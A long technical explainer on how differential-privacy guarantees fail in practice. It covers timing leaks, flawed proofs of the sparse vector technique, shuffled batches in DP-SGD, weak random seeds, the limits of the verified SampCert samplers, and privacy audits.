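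With discrete noise, the possible outputs no longer depend on rounding, which repairs one assumption of the Laplace proof. But the proof also assumes that an observer sees only the output, and the running time may now reveal something about the size of the noise. The old floating-point formula's running time revealed much less, because the formula performed the same few operations for every random number.

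The obvious remedy is to make every draw take equally long. Jin and colleagues suggest that, after the first heads, the program keep tossing the coin or wait until a fixed time has passed. They set the limit at 41 microseconds to cover the noise values that make up 99.5% of draws, which added 10.5% to the running time of their private sum. Any draw that takes longer counts as a failure and adds to delta. If the other 0.5% all ran over, delta would be 0.005, five times the 1/n ceiling for a dataset of 1,000 people. A longer limit would reduce delta but slow down every query.

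A program can also generate its noise in advance, so that the time it takes to answer doesn't depend on the noise. Some samplers have running times that don't depend on their results, but they can need many more random bits, according to *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025). Even code written to run in constant time may not do so, because the compiler can reintroduce timing differences when it optimises the program, as *DALC-CT* (2026) points out.

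Some of these remedies weaken other parts of the guarantee. Kirschte and colleagues replaced their program's Laplace and Gaussian samplers with a constant-time discrete Gaussian sampler, so the releases that had used Laplace noise needed a delta above zero. The new noise also falls on a grid, while the algorithm uses continuous noise, and they acknowledge this mismatch as a weakness.

### Putting running time into the theorem

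Instead of making every run equally long, one can treat the running time as part of the output. Write Y and T for the published figure and the running time on dataset D, and Y′ and T′ for those on a neighbouring dataset D′. The wider guarantee requires that

Pr[(Y, T) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[(Y′, T′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of pairs of a figure and a time. In *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (Ratliff and Vadhan, 2024), this is called joint output/timing privacy. Constant running time is more than it requires, because the times on neighbouring datasets only have to be hard to tell apart.

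To limit what the running time reveals, a programmer works out how much one person's record can change it, which is the equivalent of sensitivity. The program then waits for a random time before it releases the answer. Noise in a count can be negative, but a program cannot release an answer before it has finished, so the programmer adds a fixed delay and varies it in both directions. Delta has to cover the small chance that the random part would be more negative than the fixed delay allows.

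Some algorithms, such as rejection samplers, need more than a small adjustment. A rejection sampler proposes candidates and keeps each with some probability p, so the chance that it rejects the first k is (1 − p)^k. If p differs between two neighbouring datasets, the ratio of these chances grows without limit as k increases. Awan and Rao (2021), in *Privacy-Aware Rejection Sampling*, conclude that the running time then violates DP for every epsilon when delta is zero. They propose three ways to make the running time independent of the data, one of which slightly weakens the privacy guarantee.

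A guarantee with delta zero also reduces accuracy if the number of records must stay secret. In *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (Ratliff and Vadhan, 2025), the argument starts from an empty dataset, on which a program normally finishes quickly. When delta is zero, anything that can happen on one dataset must also be possible on its neighbours, which differ by one record, and therefore on every other dataset. A program that estimates the number of records must therefore sometimes finish just as quickly on a billion records and return one of the few answers it could have given for an empty dataset, almost all of which are badly wrong for a billion.

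How often the answer must be useless depends on the kind of machine the proof assumes. If the machine's only source of randomness is coin flips, the chance of a useless answer can be made small but doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. If the machine knows the number of records from the start and can draw a random number from any range in one step, the chance can shrink towards zero as the dataset grows.

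On both of these idealized machines, every instruction takes the same time, but Andrysco and colleagues showed that this is false of real processors. Ratliff and Vadhan say that their OpenDP prototype offers no guarantee against someone who measures actual running time. They expect that the theory can still work in practice, because it needs only an upper limit on the time one person's data can add. Such a limit is easy to get wrong. A programmer looking at the summing loop in Fuzz would probably have allowed for one slow addition per person, but one record slowed down almost a million additions.

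### Can a list of channels be complete?

Haeberlen and colleagues wrote that Fuzz closed all known channels that a remote attacker could use. Their list included running time, but they missed one of the things that affected it, and the later attack used that. Andrysco and colleagues say they cannot predict whether future processors will have new timing differences of this kind.

It is therefore probably impossible to list everything inside a computer that can affect its running time, but listing everything an observer receives is more realistic if the data's owner restricts access. Fuzz's designers required a dedicated machine that analysts could reach only over a network, so analysts could not measure its power use or radio emissions. The owner can also replace free-form code with a fixed set of queries. *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* (Boenisch, Munz and colleagues,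 2021) attributes the ease of attacking PINQ and Airavat to the freedom to run arbitrary code.

A hospital could go further by calculating its count overnight and publishing it at nine the next morning. Provided that the program always finished by nine, the time of publication would reveal nothing about subnormal numbers, coin tosses or any other timing effect, even one that nobody has discovered yet. However, researchers couldn't get immediate answers to their questions. Where a fixed schedule is practical, it is a stronger defence than a proof about running time, because it doesn't require anyone to know how the processor behaves.

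This works only against people who see the published figure. If the hospital rents its computer, the machine's operator can watch the program while it runs. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, which encrypts a program's memory and keeps the operator from reading it. The operator can still interrupt the program after each instruction or observe which parts of memory it uses. To protect their tree-training program, Kirschte and colleagues made it read every record on every pass and evaluate every branch of every tree, even when it didn't need the result. They also replaced ordinary arithmetic with a constant-time library that Andrysco and colleagues had written after breaking Fuzz.

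The number of records still affected the running time. Padding every dataset to one fixed size does not solve this, because the DP guarantee must also hold for larger datasets. Kirschte and colleagues instead add a random number of dummy records, about 10,000 on average. For a dataset of 120,000 records, they consider the extra computation negligible, and the privacy loss is an epsilon of 0.001 and a delta of 10^−11.

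An operator can also tamper with the privacy budget. The program stores the remaining budget in an encrypted file, and the operator can replace this file with an older copy. The program then answers the same query again with fresh noise, and averaging many answers cancels the noise out. An earlier defence, ElephantDP, prevents the release of the extra answers, but it updates its record only after the calculation. The operator can stop the program just before the update, restart it, and time the same calculation as often as needed. Kirschte and colleagues therefore log each request before the calculation starts. After a crash, the program can repeat only the latest request, with the same random seed and so the same noise.

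## Theorems applied to an algorithm they do not describe

Rounding errors and timing leaks occur when a machine runs the right algorithm imperfectly. A program with exact noise and a constant running time can still leak if no correct theorem covers its algorithm. Sometimes the published theorem is false, as it was for several versions of the sparse vector technique, so even a perfect implementation is not private. In other cases, programmers quote a true theorem but run a procedure it does not cover, as many people who train neural networks with DP-SGD have done.

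### False theorems about the sparse vector technique

Suppose a hospital wants to know which of 1,000 illnesses affect at least 100 of its patients. If it adds Laplace noise to every count with a total epsilon of 0.5, each count gets an epsilon of 0.0005 and noise of scale 2,000, which makes the answers useless. The sparse vector technique is much more accurate when few illnesses reach the threshold, because only the "above" answers use up the privacy budget one by one.

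Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, give a correct version with a proof. The operator splits epsilon into ε₁ and ε₂ and sets a limit c on the number of "above" answers. For queries with sensitivity Δ, the program then works as follows:

1. It draws one Laplace noise value ρ with scale Δ/ε₁ and adds it to the threshold.
2. For each query, it adds fresh Laplace noise with scale 2cΔ/ε₂ to the true answer.
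3. It outputs "above" if the noisy answer is at least as large as the noisy threshold, and "below" otherwise.
4. It stops after the c-th "above".

With epsilon 0.5 split equally and c = 5, the noise on each count has scale 40, whether the hospital asks about a thousand illnesses or a million.

The "below" answers add so little privacy loss because they all share one noisy threshold. An extra patient may raise every count by 1, which makes every "below" less likely. Raising the threshold noise ρ by 1 offsets all these changes at once, and changes its density by a factor of at most e^ε₁. A run of "below" answers of any length therefore adds at most ε₁ to the privacy loss. An "above" answer becomes harder to reach because the threshold is higher and the count may also have fallen by 1. The noise on that count has to cover a gap of 2, which adds at most ε₂/c. There are at most c such answers,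 so the total privacy loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂.

Lyu and colleagues compared their algorithm with five earlier versions. The one in Dwork and Roth's 2014 textbook is private, though it adds more noise than necessary. The other four do not provide the epsilon stated in their proofs.

The algorithm in Roth's 2011 lecture notes outputs the noisy count instead of the word "above". That count must be at least as large as the noisy threshold, so publishing it reveals something about ρ, and the "below" answers use little privacy budget only while ρ stays secret. This version does not satisfy DP for any finite epsilon. The proof does not account for the leak because one step omits the condition that a published count must reach the noisy threshold.

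Lee and Clifton (2014) used the technique to find sets of items that often occur together, with noise that did not grow with c, the number of sets to find. For counts like theirs, the epsilon actually guaranteed is (1 + 3c)/4 times the one they claimed. They looked for between 50 and 400 sets, so the factor ranged from about 38 to 300.

Chen and colleagues (2015) removed the limit on the number of "above" answers, and Stoddard and colleagues (2014) removed both that limit and the noise on the individual answers. Neither version satisfies DP for any finite epsilon. Lyu and colleagues prove this for the Stoddard version with an example that uses two queries, and a slight variation of that example applies to the hospital.

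The threshold is 100, and exactly 100 patients have asthma. The number with diabetes is 101 if one particular woman is in the data and 100 if she is not. With epsilon 0.5 split equally, the noise added to the threshold, ρ, has scale 4. If the woman is in the data, the program answers "below" for asthma and "above" for diabetes whenever ρ is between 0 and 1, which happens in about 11% of runs. If she is not, the program compares two equal counts with the same noisy threshold, so it always gives the same answer twice. An observer who sees "below" followed by "above" therefore knows for certain that she is in the data. In the correct version, each count has its own noise, so two equal counts can also produce "below" followed by "above".

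The proofs by Lee and Clifton, Chen and colleagues, and Stoddard and colleagues share a different mistake. If all the answers are "below", raising the threshold compensates for the change in the data, and if they are all "above", lowering it does. In either case alone, the privacy loss is only ε/2. The proofs combined these two bounds to cover mixed answers, but a single threshold cannot move up and down at once. The mathematical error is replacing the integral of a product with the product of two integrals.

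These proofs were also difficult to refute. An earlier paper had argued that three of the versions were not private. Lyu and colleagues noticed that the same reasoning would "prove" that their own correct algorithm was not private, so that argument was wrong too.

Roth's notes drew on theoretical work whose main results still hold with a corrected algorithm, and later papers such as *Continual Release of Densest Subgraphs* (2025) use the version by Lyu and colleagues. The three applied papers from 2014 and 2015 claimed better accuracy for a given level of privacy, but their accuracy drops significantly with a correct algorithm.

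### Poisson sampling in the proof, shuffling in the code

DP-SGD trains a network on one small batch of records at a time. The proof by Abadi and colleagues assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch with probability q, independently of the others. This sampling greatly strengthens the guarantee, because an observer doesn't know whether a given record was used in a given step.

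To see why, suppose that a single step satisfies DP with some epsilon and delta zero for the records in the batch. Write P₁ for the probability of some outcome if the woman's record joins the batch, and P₀ for its probability if it does not. With her record in the dataset, the probability of the outcome is

(1 − q)P₀ + qP₁ ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · P₀.

If q is 1% and epsilon is 0.5, the factor is 1.0065 instead of 1.65, so the step has an epsilon of about 0.0065. Gaussian noise needs a more complicated calculation, but the principle is the same. The argument requires P₀ to be the probability of the outcome on the neighbouring dataset, which lacks her record. That holds under Poisson sampling because her presence does not affect which other records are in the batch.

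Much training code instead shuffles the records and cuts the list into batches of equal size. Picking records at random is slow when the dataset is too large for memory, and many machine learning systems run efficiently only with batches of a fixed size. Abadi and colleagues said that batches are shuffled in practice and that they assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. By 2021, *Differentially Private Federated Learning for Cancer Prediction* had warned that the privacy calculations in two popular libraries, Opacus and TensorFlow Privacy, do not apply to shuffled batches. People kept reporting the epsilon calculated for Poisson sampling, apparently because they thought the difference was negligible.

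Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that it can be very large. When batches have a fixed size, another record takes the woman's place in every batch she is not in. The other records can therefore reveal which batch she is in, and the observer can focus on that one.

In their example, the program publishes a noisy sum for each batch. The woman's record contributes +1, and all the other records contribute −1. The neighbouring dataset has a blank record in her place, which contributes 0. With batches of size b, a batch without her adds up to −b. Her own batch adds up to −b + 2, or to −b + 1 if her record is blank. An observer who adds b to each published sum gets numbers scattered around 0, except for one centred on 2 or 1.

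Suppose there are 10,000 batches and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. The largest number on the list exceeds 2.2 in about 31% of runs if her record is real and in about 0.15% if it is blank, a ratio of 200. According to the Poisson calculation, this program satisfies DP with an epsilon of 4 (which allows a ratio of 55) and a delta of about 1 in 100,000. Chua and colleagues proved that with shuffled batches, delta is at least 0.226 at that epsilon.

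They also compared epsilons at a fixed delta of one in a million, for a single pass through the data in 10,000 steps. With a noise level of 0.5, epsilon is below 1.96 under Poisson sampling and above 10.994 with shuffling, so the permitted probability ratio rises from about 7 to about 60,000. Going through the data in a fixed order gives an epsilon of 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy in this case. At a noise level of 1.3, the bounds for Poisson sampling and shuffling are 0.031 and 0.26. At large enough epsilons, though, shuffling does better, because it needs a smaller delta than Poisson sampling. A follow-up paper, *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), also found substantial gaps for several passes through the data.

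### Audits of shuffled training

These comparisons use simple sums, and it was unclear how much they mattered for real models. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) measured the leakage by running programs many times and letting an attacker guess which of two neighbouring datasets each run had used. The attacker's error rates give a lower bound on the true epsilon.

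Researchers audited 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private image classifiers and language models. One of the papers reported the epsilon for Poisson sampling but stated that the data had been shuffled instead. About two-thirds of the combinations leaked substantially more than the Poisson calculation allows. For one image classifier, that calculation gives an epsilon of 7.53, but the audit measured at least 13.54. The largest gap was for a language model, with a calculated epsilon of 3.00 and an audited one of 12.73.

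These tests again used simple sums and an attacker who controls every record's contribution, so they do not show that anyone could extract data from the published models. Annamalai and colleagues then trained small networks and let the attacker control only the target's gradient and one other in each batch. With a claimed epsilon of 1.0, they measured 3.46 for batches of 100 images but only 0.96 for batches of 1,000. When the attacker controlled only the target's gradient, the measured epsilon never exceeded the claimed one. The practical risk may be modest for large batches and weak attackers, but the quoted epsilon is supposed to hold against even the strongest attackers.

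Some programs do not shuffle properly. When a dataset is too large for memory, the data loader (the code that feeds records to the training program) may shuffle only a small part of it at a time. In a test with 10,000 records and a claimed epsilon of 0.1, shuffling in blocks of 1,000 raised the measured epsilon from 0.09 to 0.29. Other programs batch the data and then shuffle the batches, so the same records always stay together. This raised the measured epsilon to 1.00. Annamalai and colleagues found this order in 290 public code files and the correct order in about 10,800, though these files were for ordinary training without differential privacy.

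### Changing the code or changing the theorem

Developers can repair the mismatch by making the code use Poisson sampling, or theorists can repair it by analysing the procedure the code already follows.

Opacus has an option for Poisson sampling, and TensorFlow Privacy's reporting function prints a reminder that its figures assume it. *Scalable DP-SGD* showed how to do Poisson sampling on very large datasets by spreading the work across machines. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) reports that recent large training runs for private language models have used a modified form of Poisson sampling. Because Poisson batches vary in size, these runs fill small batches with blank records and drop records from batches that exceed a maximum.

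Dropping records from batches that exceed the size limit creates a new mismatch between the algorithm and the theorem. If a person's record is removed from such a batch, a record that would have been dropped can take its place. The sum then loses one gradient and gains another, which doubles the sensitivity. In a recent analysis by Ganesh, this increases the computed privacy loss only to the extent that batches overflow, but operators still have to keep the average batch size well below the maximum.

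The Poisson theorem also assumes that nobody learns the size of each batch. This is reasonable when one trusted organisation does all the training, but if the data stay on people's phones, the server can learn the batch size by counting the messages it receives.

Feldman and colleagues solve both problems by adding a random number of blank records to each batch before cutting it to size. They prove that removing a person then amounts to replacing one record with a blank, so the sensitivity does not double. In their experiments, revealing the disguised batch sizes raised epsilon by less than 1% once the average number of blanks equalled the standard deviation of the batch size. Poisson batches averaging 10,000 records would need about 100 blanks on average.

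Other researchers have developed sampling schemes with their own privacy calculations. *Less Random, More Private* (2026) analyses a scheme that is more constrained than Poisson sampling and needs up to 9.6% less noise for the same privacy guarantee.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports, however, that many large-scale implementations still use shuffling for efficiency. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) analyses shuffling because DP-SGD usually runs that way in practice.

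### The wrong definition of a neighbour

A theorem can also describe the right algorithm but the wrong pair of datasets. Suppose the hospital publishes the sum of its patients' body temperatures, each limited to the range from 35 to 42 °C. Replacing one patient with another changes the sum by at most 7, so Laplace noise of scale 14 gives an epsilon of 0.5. But adding or removing a patient can change the sum by as much as 42, which gives an epsilon of 42/14 = 3. If the hospital quotes 0.5 for adding or removing a record, it claims a much stronger guarantee than it provides.

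Replacement is a stricter definition than removal for DP-SGD, as it is for histograms. If the program clips gradients to length 1, removing a record changes their sum by at most 1, but replacing it can change the sum by 2, because the new gradient may point in the opposite direction. Chua and colleagues give a general conversion from removal to replacement that doubles epsilon and multiplies delta by 1 + e^ε. A model with an epsilon of 3 and a delta of 1 in 100,000 under removal is therefore only guaranteed an epsilon of 6 and a delta of about 21 in 100,000 under replacement.

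The definition of neighbouring datasets also determines whether the size of the dataset is secret. If neighbours differ by the replacement of one record, they all have the same number of records, so a program can use that number freely. If they differ by the addition or removal of one record, publishing the exact number does not satisfy DP for any finite epsilon.

The usual proof for DP-SGD covers only the noisy sum of the gradients, but many programs then divide that sum by the expected batch size, which is the sampling rate q times the number of records N. Dividing by a fixed public number is harmless, but if the divisor changes with the data, adding one record shrinks the noise by a factor of N/(N + 1).

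An observer who knows the gradients can estimate the size of the noise, because every parameter of the network has its own noise value. With a million parameters, the estimate is accurate to about 0.07%. One extra record changes the noise by 0.1% in a dataset of 1,000 records, which is partly detectable, but the change in a dataset of a million would be far too small to detect this way.

In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) analysed this step and found that the guarantee weakens as the number of parameters grows. They also audited four published training methods on small datasets and in all four measured more leakage than the usual theorem allows. Opacus has changed its divisor, and recent versions use the expected batch size rounded down to a whole number. The instrumented tests by Cebere and colleagues flagged the same dependence on dataset size.

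An operator can avoid the problem by fixing the divisor in advance. Cebere and colleagues recommend that libraries store the neighbour definition with the privacy calculation to prevent mix-ups between definitions. Google's accounting library and Tumult Analytics already make users choose a definition.

### What a proof checker would catch

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. Three of the sparse vector proofs split one integral into two, and the proof in Roth's notes dropped a condition. Both steps are invalid, and a proof checker would have caught them. *Proving Differential Privacy with Shadow Execution* (2019) calls the proof "notoriously tricky" to write by hand and presents a tool that verified a correct version, with some annotations from the programmer. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) contains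 a machine-checked proof for the case where all queries are fixed in advance. The same project also verified noise samplers.

The same check would not have helped with DP-SGD. The theorem about Poisson sampling is true, so a checker would accept its proof however the training program picked its batches. Someone has to compare the theorem with the data loader, or an audit has to expose the difference.

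A verification tool could catch the mismatch if it analysed the training program itself, including the data loader. A sound tool would fail to prove the Poisson epsilon for shuffled batches in the cases where Chua and colleagues showed that figure to be false. But the user would still have to define which datasets count as neighbours. The tool could correctly verify the hospital's epsilon of 0.5 for replacing a patient, and the hospital could still publish that number alongside a promise about adding or removing one.

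## Code and hardware that the proof takes on trust

Even if the theorem is true and describes the right algorithm, the privacy guarantee for the hospital's noisy count still depends on every layer of code and hardware in its trusted computing base (TCB). A fault in any layer can cancel the guarantee without making the published statistics look wrong. Garfinkel and Leclerc (2020), in *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy*, point out that cryptography has the same problem, because it is hard to tell a working system from a compromised one.

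### What the theorem needs from each layer

The query code has to return a number that one patient's data can change by at most 1, but the number doesn't have to be correct. If a programmer types the wrong diagnosis code, the hospital publishes a useless statistic, and the privacy guarantee still holds as long as the code stays within that limit.

The noise sampler must produce each output with the probability in the formula, or with a total error small enough to include in delta. It makes noise from random bits, so it depends on a generator whose bits are uniform, independent, and unpredictable to the observer.

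Some samplers depend on the mathematical library more than others. Mironov's snapping mechanism and interval refining both rely on its logarithm function. Exact discrete samplers can avoid logarithms, but they still need integer arithmetic that never overflows.

The compiler or interpreter has to preserve the meaning of the program, including its rounding. Many C compilers have an option to reorder floating-point sums as if they were sums of real numbers. The program runs faster, but a proof that tracked the rounding errors for a particular order of addition may no longer apply.

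The processor has to carry out each instruction as its manual describes. Garfinkel and Leclerc mention AMD systems whose built-in random number generator stopped providing random values after the computer was suspended and woken up. Linux developers responded in 2019 by adding a check on the output of such generators.

### Guessing the seed

A program's noise is only as secret as the seed of its pseudo-random generator. Suppose the hospital publishes 100 counts, each with whole-number Laplace noise of scale 2, and its program seeds the generator with the time of day in seconds, so there are only 86,400 possible seeds.

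An observer who already knows ten of the true counts can subtract them from the published figures to get ten noise values. The observer then runs the program with every possible seed and looks for one that produces those ten values. A wrong seed matches any one value about 13% of the time, so the chance that some wrong seed matches all ten is roughly 1 in 8,000. The right seed also gives the noise in the other 90 counts, and subtracting that noise from the published figures gives the exact counts. The program therefore satisfies differential privacy with a finite epsilon only if delta is close to 1.

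A longer seed makes the search harder but does not remove the weakness in principle. An ordinary computer can try all four billion values of a 32-bit seed. Nobody can try every 256-bit seed, but 100 noise values would almost certainly match only one, so an observer with unlimited computing power could still find it. The definition of DP does not limit the observer's computing power. Garfinkel and Leclerc therefore say that pure DP, the version with delta zero, is inconsistent with any pseudo-random generator.

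Theorists avoid this problem by considering only observers with limited computing power. A cryptographic generator is supposed to produce bits that no feasible test can distinguish from truly random ones with more than a tiny advantage η. The earlier argument about total variation distance then works for every set S that the observer can feasibly test for, and delta again grows by (1 + e^ε)η. But nobody has proved that η is tiny. The Census Bureau's generator relies on the cipher AES, and Garfinkel and Leclerc know of no formal proof that AES makes a secure generator. People trust it because decades of study have not revealed a significant weakness.

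The Mersenne Twister, Python's default random number generator, is not cryptographic, and an attacker can break it without a search. Its internal state consists of 624 numbers of 32 bits each, and anyone who sees 624 outputs in a row can work out all the later ones. Garfinkel and Leclerc sketch how an attacker could use this against a census. Most cells in a detailed census table have a true count of zero, so the figures published for them are just the noise. If each noise value uses two outputs, 312 such cells in a row reveal the generator's state. A 313th confirms it, and the attacker can then compute the noise in the remaining cells.

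The attacker would first have to recover the generator's raw output from each noise value, so Garfinkel and Leclerc do not consider the attack immediately practical. They still advise against relying on this difficulty, because nobody designs noise samplers to be hard to reverse. Mironov's attack had already reversed the usual Laplace formula.

A good generator can also fail if two runs start from the same seed. Suppose the hospital publishes its count on Monday, admits one woman, and publishes the count again on Tuesday. If both runs use the same seed and settings, they add the same noise, so an observer can subtract one count from the other to cancel the noise and learn whether she has the illness.

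The effects of milder defects in randomness are less clear. *Empirical Analysis of Randomness Quality in Differential Privacy Mechanisms* (2026) notes that earlier work on the question was theoretical, and aims to measure the effects on running programs.

### Random bits for the 2020 census

The US Census Bureau's program adds noise to detailed tables for the whole country, each state, each county and so on, down to about eight million blocks. Even cells with a true count of zero need noise. Garfinkel and Leclerc, who both worked at the Bureau, estimated that at 64 random bits per cell, the 2020 census would need roughly 90 terabytes of random data, compared with only a few tens of gigabytes of census data.

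The Bureau's developers had trouble finding a suitable source of random numbers. Their first prototype used the Mersenne Twister. After learning about its weakness, they reseeded it from the operating system before every draw, but this was too slow. They wrongly assumed that Intel's version of Python used the random number generator built into Intel processors. They then used Intel's mkl_random library in a full test of the system in 2018, but dropped it after further testing revealed several flaws.

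The developers next planned to take all the random bits directly from the processors, using the RDRAND instruction. A cluster of 20 machines could have produced the 90 terabytes in about 12 minutes. Outside reviewers objected that nobody can audit a generator sealed inside a chip. Some recommended /dev/urandom, the Linux source of random bytes, which mixes bits from several places. That would have taken about eight hours, because each machine has only one such source and its processor cores must take turns using it. The developers also worried that cloud machines copied from one master image might start with the same seed.

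By 2020 they had settled on a compromise. Each processor core would run its own AES-based generator, seeded with a mix of bits from the chip and from /dev/urandom, so a flaw in one source alone would not make the seed predictable.

The code that calls a generator can also introduce errors. If the chip has no random value ready, RDRAND returns zero and sets a separate flag to signal the failure. Garfinkel and Leclerc found that a Python package never checked this flag, so a program could have used zeros as if they were random. The package's developer promptly fixed the error. Official certification does not rule out such mistakes. Garfinkel and Leclerc cite a review of hundreds of certified products that used an older standard generator. In twelve of them, the generator's key, which should have been secret, was a fixed value in the source code.

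### What SampCert proves

A machine-checked proof can remove the need to trust the sampler's algorithm. The largest effort of this kind in DP is SampCert, which de Medeiros and colleagues present in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*. SampCert contains more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's samplers for discrete Laplace and discrete Gaussian noise.

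De Medeiros and colleagues wrote the samplers in a small language whose four basic operations are to return a value, run steps in sequence, fetch a random byte, and loop. In Lean, each program is a function that assigns a probability to every possible output, and the correctness proof shows that these probabilities equal those in the mathematical formula.

Loops are the hard part, because a sampler has no fixed limit on the number of rounds. The proof for the coin-tossing loop inside the Laplace sampler shows how they dealt with this. If each toss comes up tails with probability t, the first heads should come on toss n with probability (1 − t) · t^(n−1). The proof has three steps:

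1. It cuts the loop off after n + 1 rounds and shows that the probability of returning n is then exactly (1 − t) · t^(n−1).
2. It shows that allowing more rounds never changes that probability, so the full loop has it too.
3. It shows that the probabilities for all n add up to 1, so the loop stops with probability 1.

Once Lean has confirmed the formula for the noise, the privacy proof doesn't need to refer to the code. It compares probabilities on neighbouring datasets, much like the pencil-and-paper proof for continuous Laplace noise. This separation let de Medeiros and colleagues speed up the sampler late in the project. They proved that a second algorithm produces the same distribution, and had the program use whichever algorithm was faster for each noise scale. The privacy proofs needed only superficial changes. The resulting Gaussian sampler ran more than twice as fast as the original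 code by Canonne and colleagues.

SampCert also proves the composition theorem and the rule that later use of a released figure does not weaken the privacy guarantee. For a histogram, it proves that one person changes each bar by at most 1. But a programmer who writes a new query has to prove its sensitivity, because that proof is a condition of the noise theorem.

Amazon has deployed only the samplers. Its existing query code belongs to a highly optimised database and would be harder to replace. The proof therefore doesn't cover the sensitivity calculations in that code, and if one of them is too low, the verified sampler will add too little noise.

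### What SampCert leaves on trust

Lean checks the samplers as mathematical objects, which must then be converted into runnable programs. SampCert has two ways to do this. In the first, Lean's own compiler produces the program, and 57 lines of handwritten C++ supply the four basic operations and a function that starts the sampler. In the second, which Amazon uses, a Lean program translates the sampler into another language, Dafny, and Dafny's compiler turns that into Python.

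Whichever route a company chooses, it has to trust the translation, the compilers or interpreter, the operating system and the processor. De Medeiros and colleagues also used a standard statistical test to compare samples from the finished programs with the expected distributions. This test can expose a gross mistake in the translation, but it would not detect a predictable seed, because predictable noise can have exactly the right distribution.

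The proof also assumes that each random byte is equally likely to take any of its 256 values, independently of the others. In the first route, a short C++ function reads the byte from /dev/urandom, and the code printed in the paper does not check whether the read succeeded. If it failed, the sampler would use whatever value was already in memory. Such a failure is unlikely on a normal machine, and Amazon uses the other route. But the Lean theorem would remain true even if the noise became predictable.

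Verified cryptography also relies on unverified code for its randomness. The documentation for HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, warns that its file for fetching random bytes is handwritten and belongs to the trusted computing base, the code that the proof assumes is correct. It advises users to review that file. Proofs about randomness can show what happens to random bits after the program receives them, but they don't cover the source of those bits.

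SampCert's theorems also cover only outputs, so a verified discrete sampler's running time can still reveal how much noise it added. De Medeiros and colleagues leave timing to future work.

### How verified compilers and servers have held up

There is more evidence about verified software outside DP. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found over three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

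One of the compilers, CompCert, comes with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles. Yang and colleagues, quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), say that CompCert had none of the bugs they found in the middle part of every other compiler, where most optimisation takes place. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors.

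That is impressive, but it provides little evidence about floating-point noise samplers, because Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers (jifengwu2k, 2022, *Paper Reading*).

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, by reviewing the code and testing it under conditions such as lost network packets and interrupted disk writes (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent in a specified sense.

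"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. More than eight months of searching found none in the protocols that coordinate the servers. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and mature unverified systems have many bugs in theirs.

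Most of the bugs in the connecting layer came from wrong assumptions about the operating system or the network. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, so the server crashed when only part of it arrived. Verdi also deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment destroyed data. SampCert makes a similar mistake when it reads a random byte without checking that the operating system delivered one.

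One crash did occur in code generated from a verified function. When one Verdi server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, another tried to build a list of the requests the first had missed and ran out of memory for nested function calls. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

The bugs in specifications and tools were harder to notice because they did not make the servers misbehave. IronFleet's servers avoided carrying out a repeated request twice, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the feature part of the property they had set out to prove. In two other cases, a fault in the verification tools could make them accept an incorrect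 program.

Fonseca and colleagues studied only three research prototypes and did not look for bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, so their results can't show how many faults lie deeper in the trusted computing base. But they examined the verified protocols closely and found no faults in them, and Yang and colleagues had a similar result with the verified core of CompCert. Most of the faults that Fonseca and colleagues found were where verified code met unverified code.

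The connecting layer, the specifications and the supporting tools were usually only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of the TCB, so testing them thoroughly is realistic. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for these parts that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. In a DP system that uses SampCert, the equivalent parts are the sensitivity calculations, the translated sampler and the code that fetches random bytes.

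## Testing a guarantee that has been proved

The usual way to test software, comparing its output with the right answer, doesn't work for the hospital's noisy count, because a published figure of 103 looks as plausible with far too little noise as with enough. But DP limits how well anyone can guess whether a particular person is in the data, so a tester can try to guess this as an attacker would. If the guesses are better than the limit allows, the program does not satisfy its claimed epsilon and delta. Researchers call this a privacy audit, and they used such audits to measure the effect of shuffling in DP-SGD.

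### From good guesses to a bound on epsilon

Suppose an attacker sees one output and has to guess whether it came from D, which contains the woman's record, or from D′, which does not. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the attacker guesses "in the data" when she is. The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of the same guess when she is not. If S is the set of outputs that lead to this guess, the TPR is the probability of S under D, and the FPR is its probability under D′. The DP inequality for S then becomes

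TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Every attack therefore gives a lower bound on epsilon:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

An attacker who correctly flags 50% of the people in the data and wrongly flags 1% of the others has a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.01. If delta is negligible, e^ε must be at least 0.5/0.01 = 50, so epsilon is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. If the developers claim an epsilon of 1, they are wrong, even if nobody can find a mistake in their proof.

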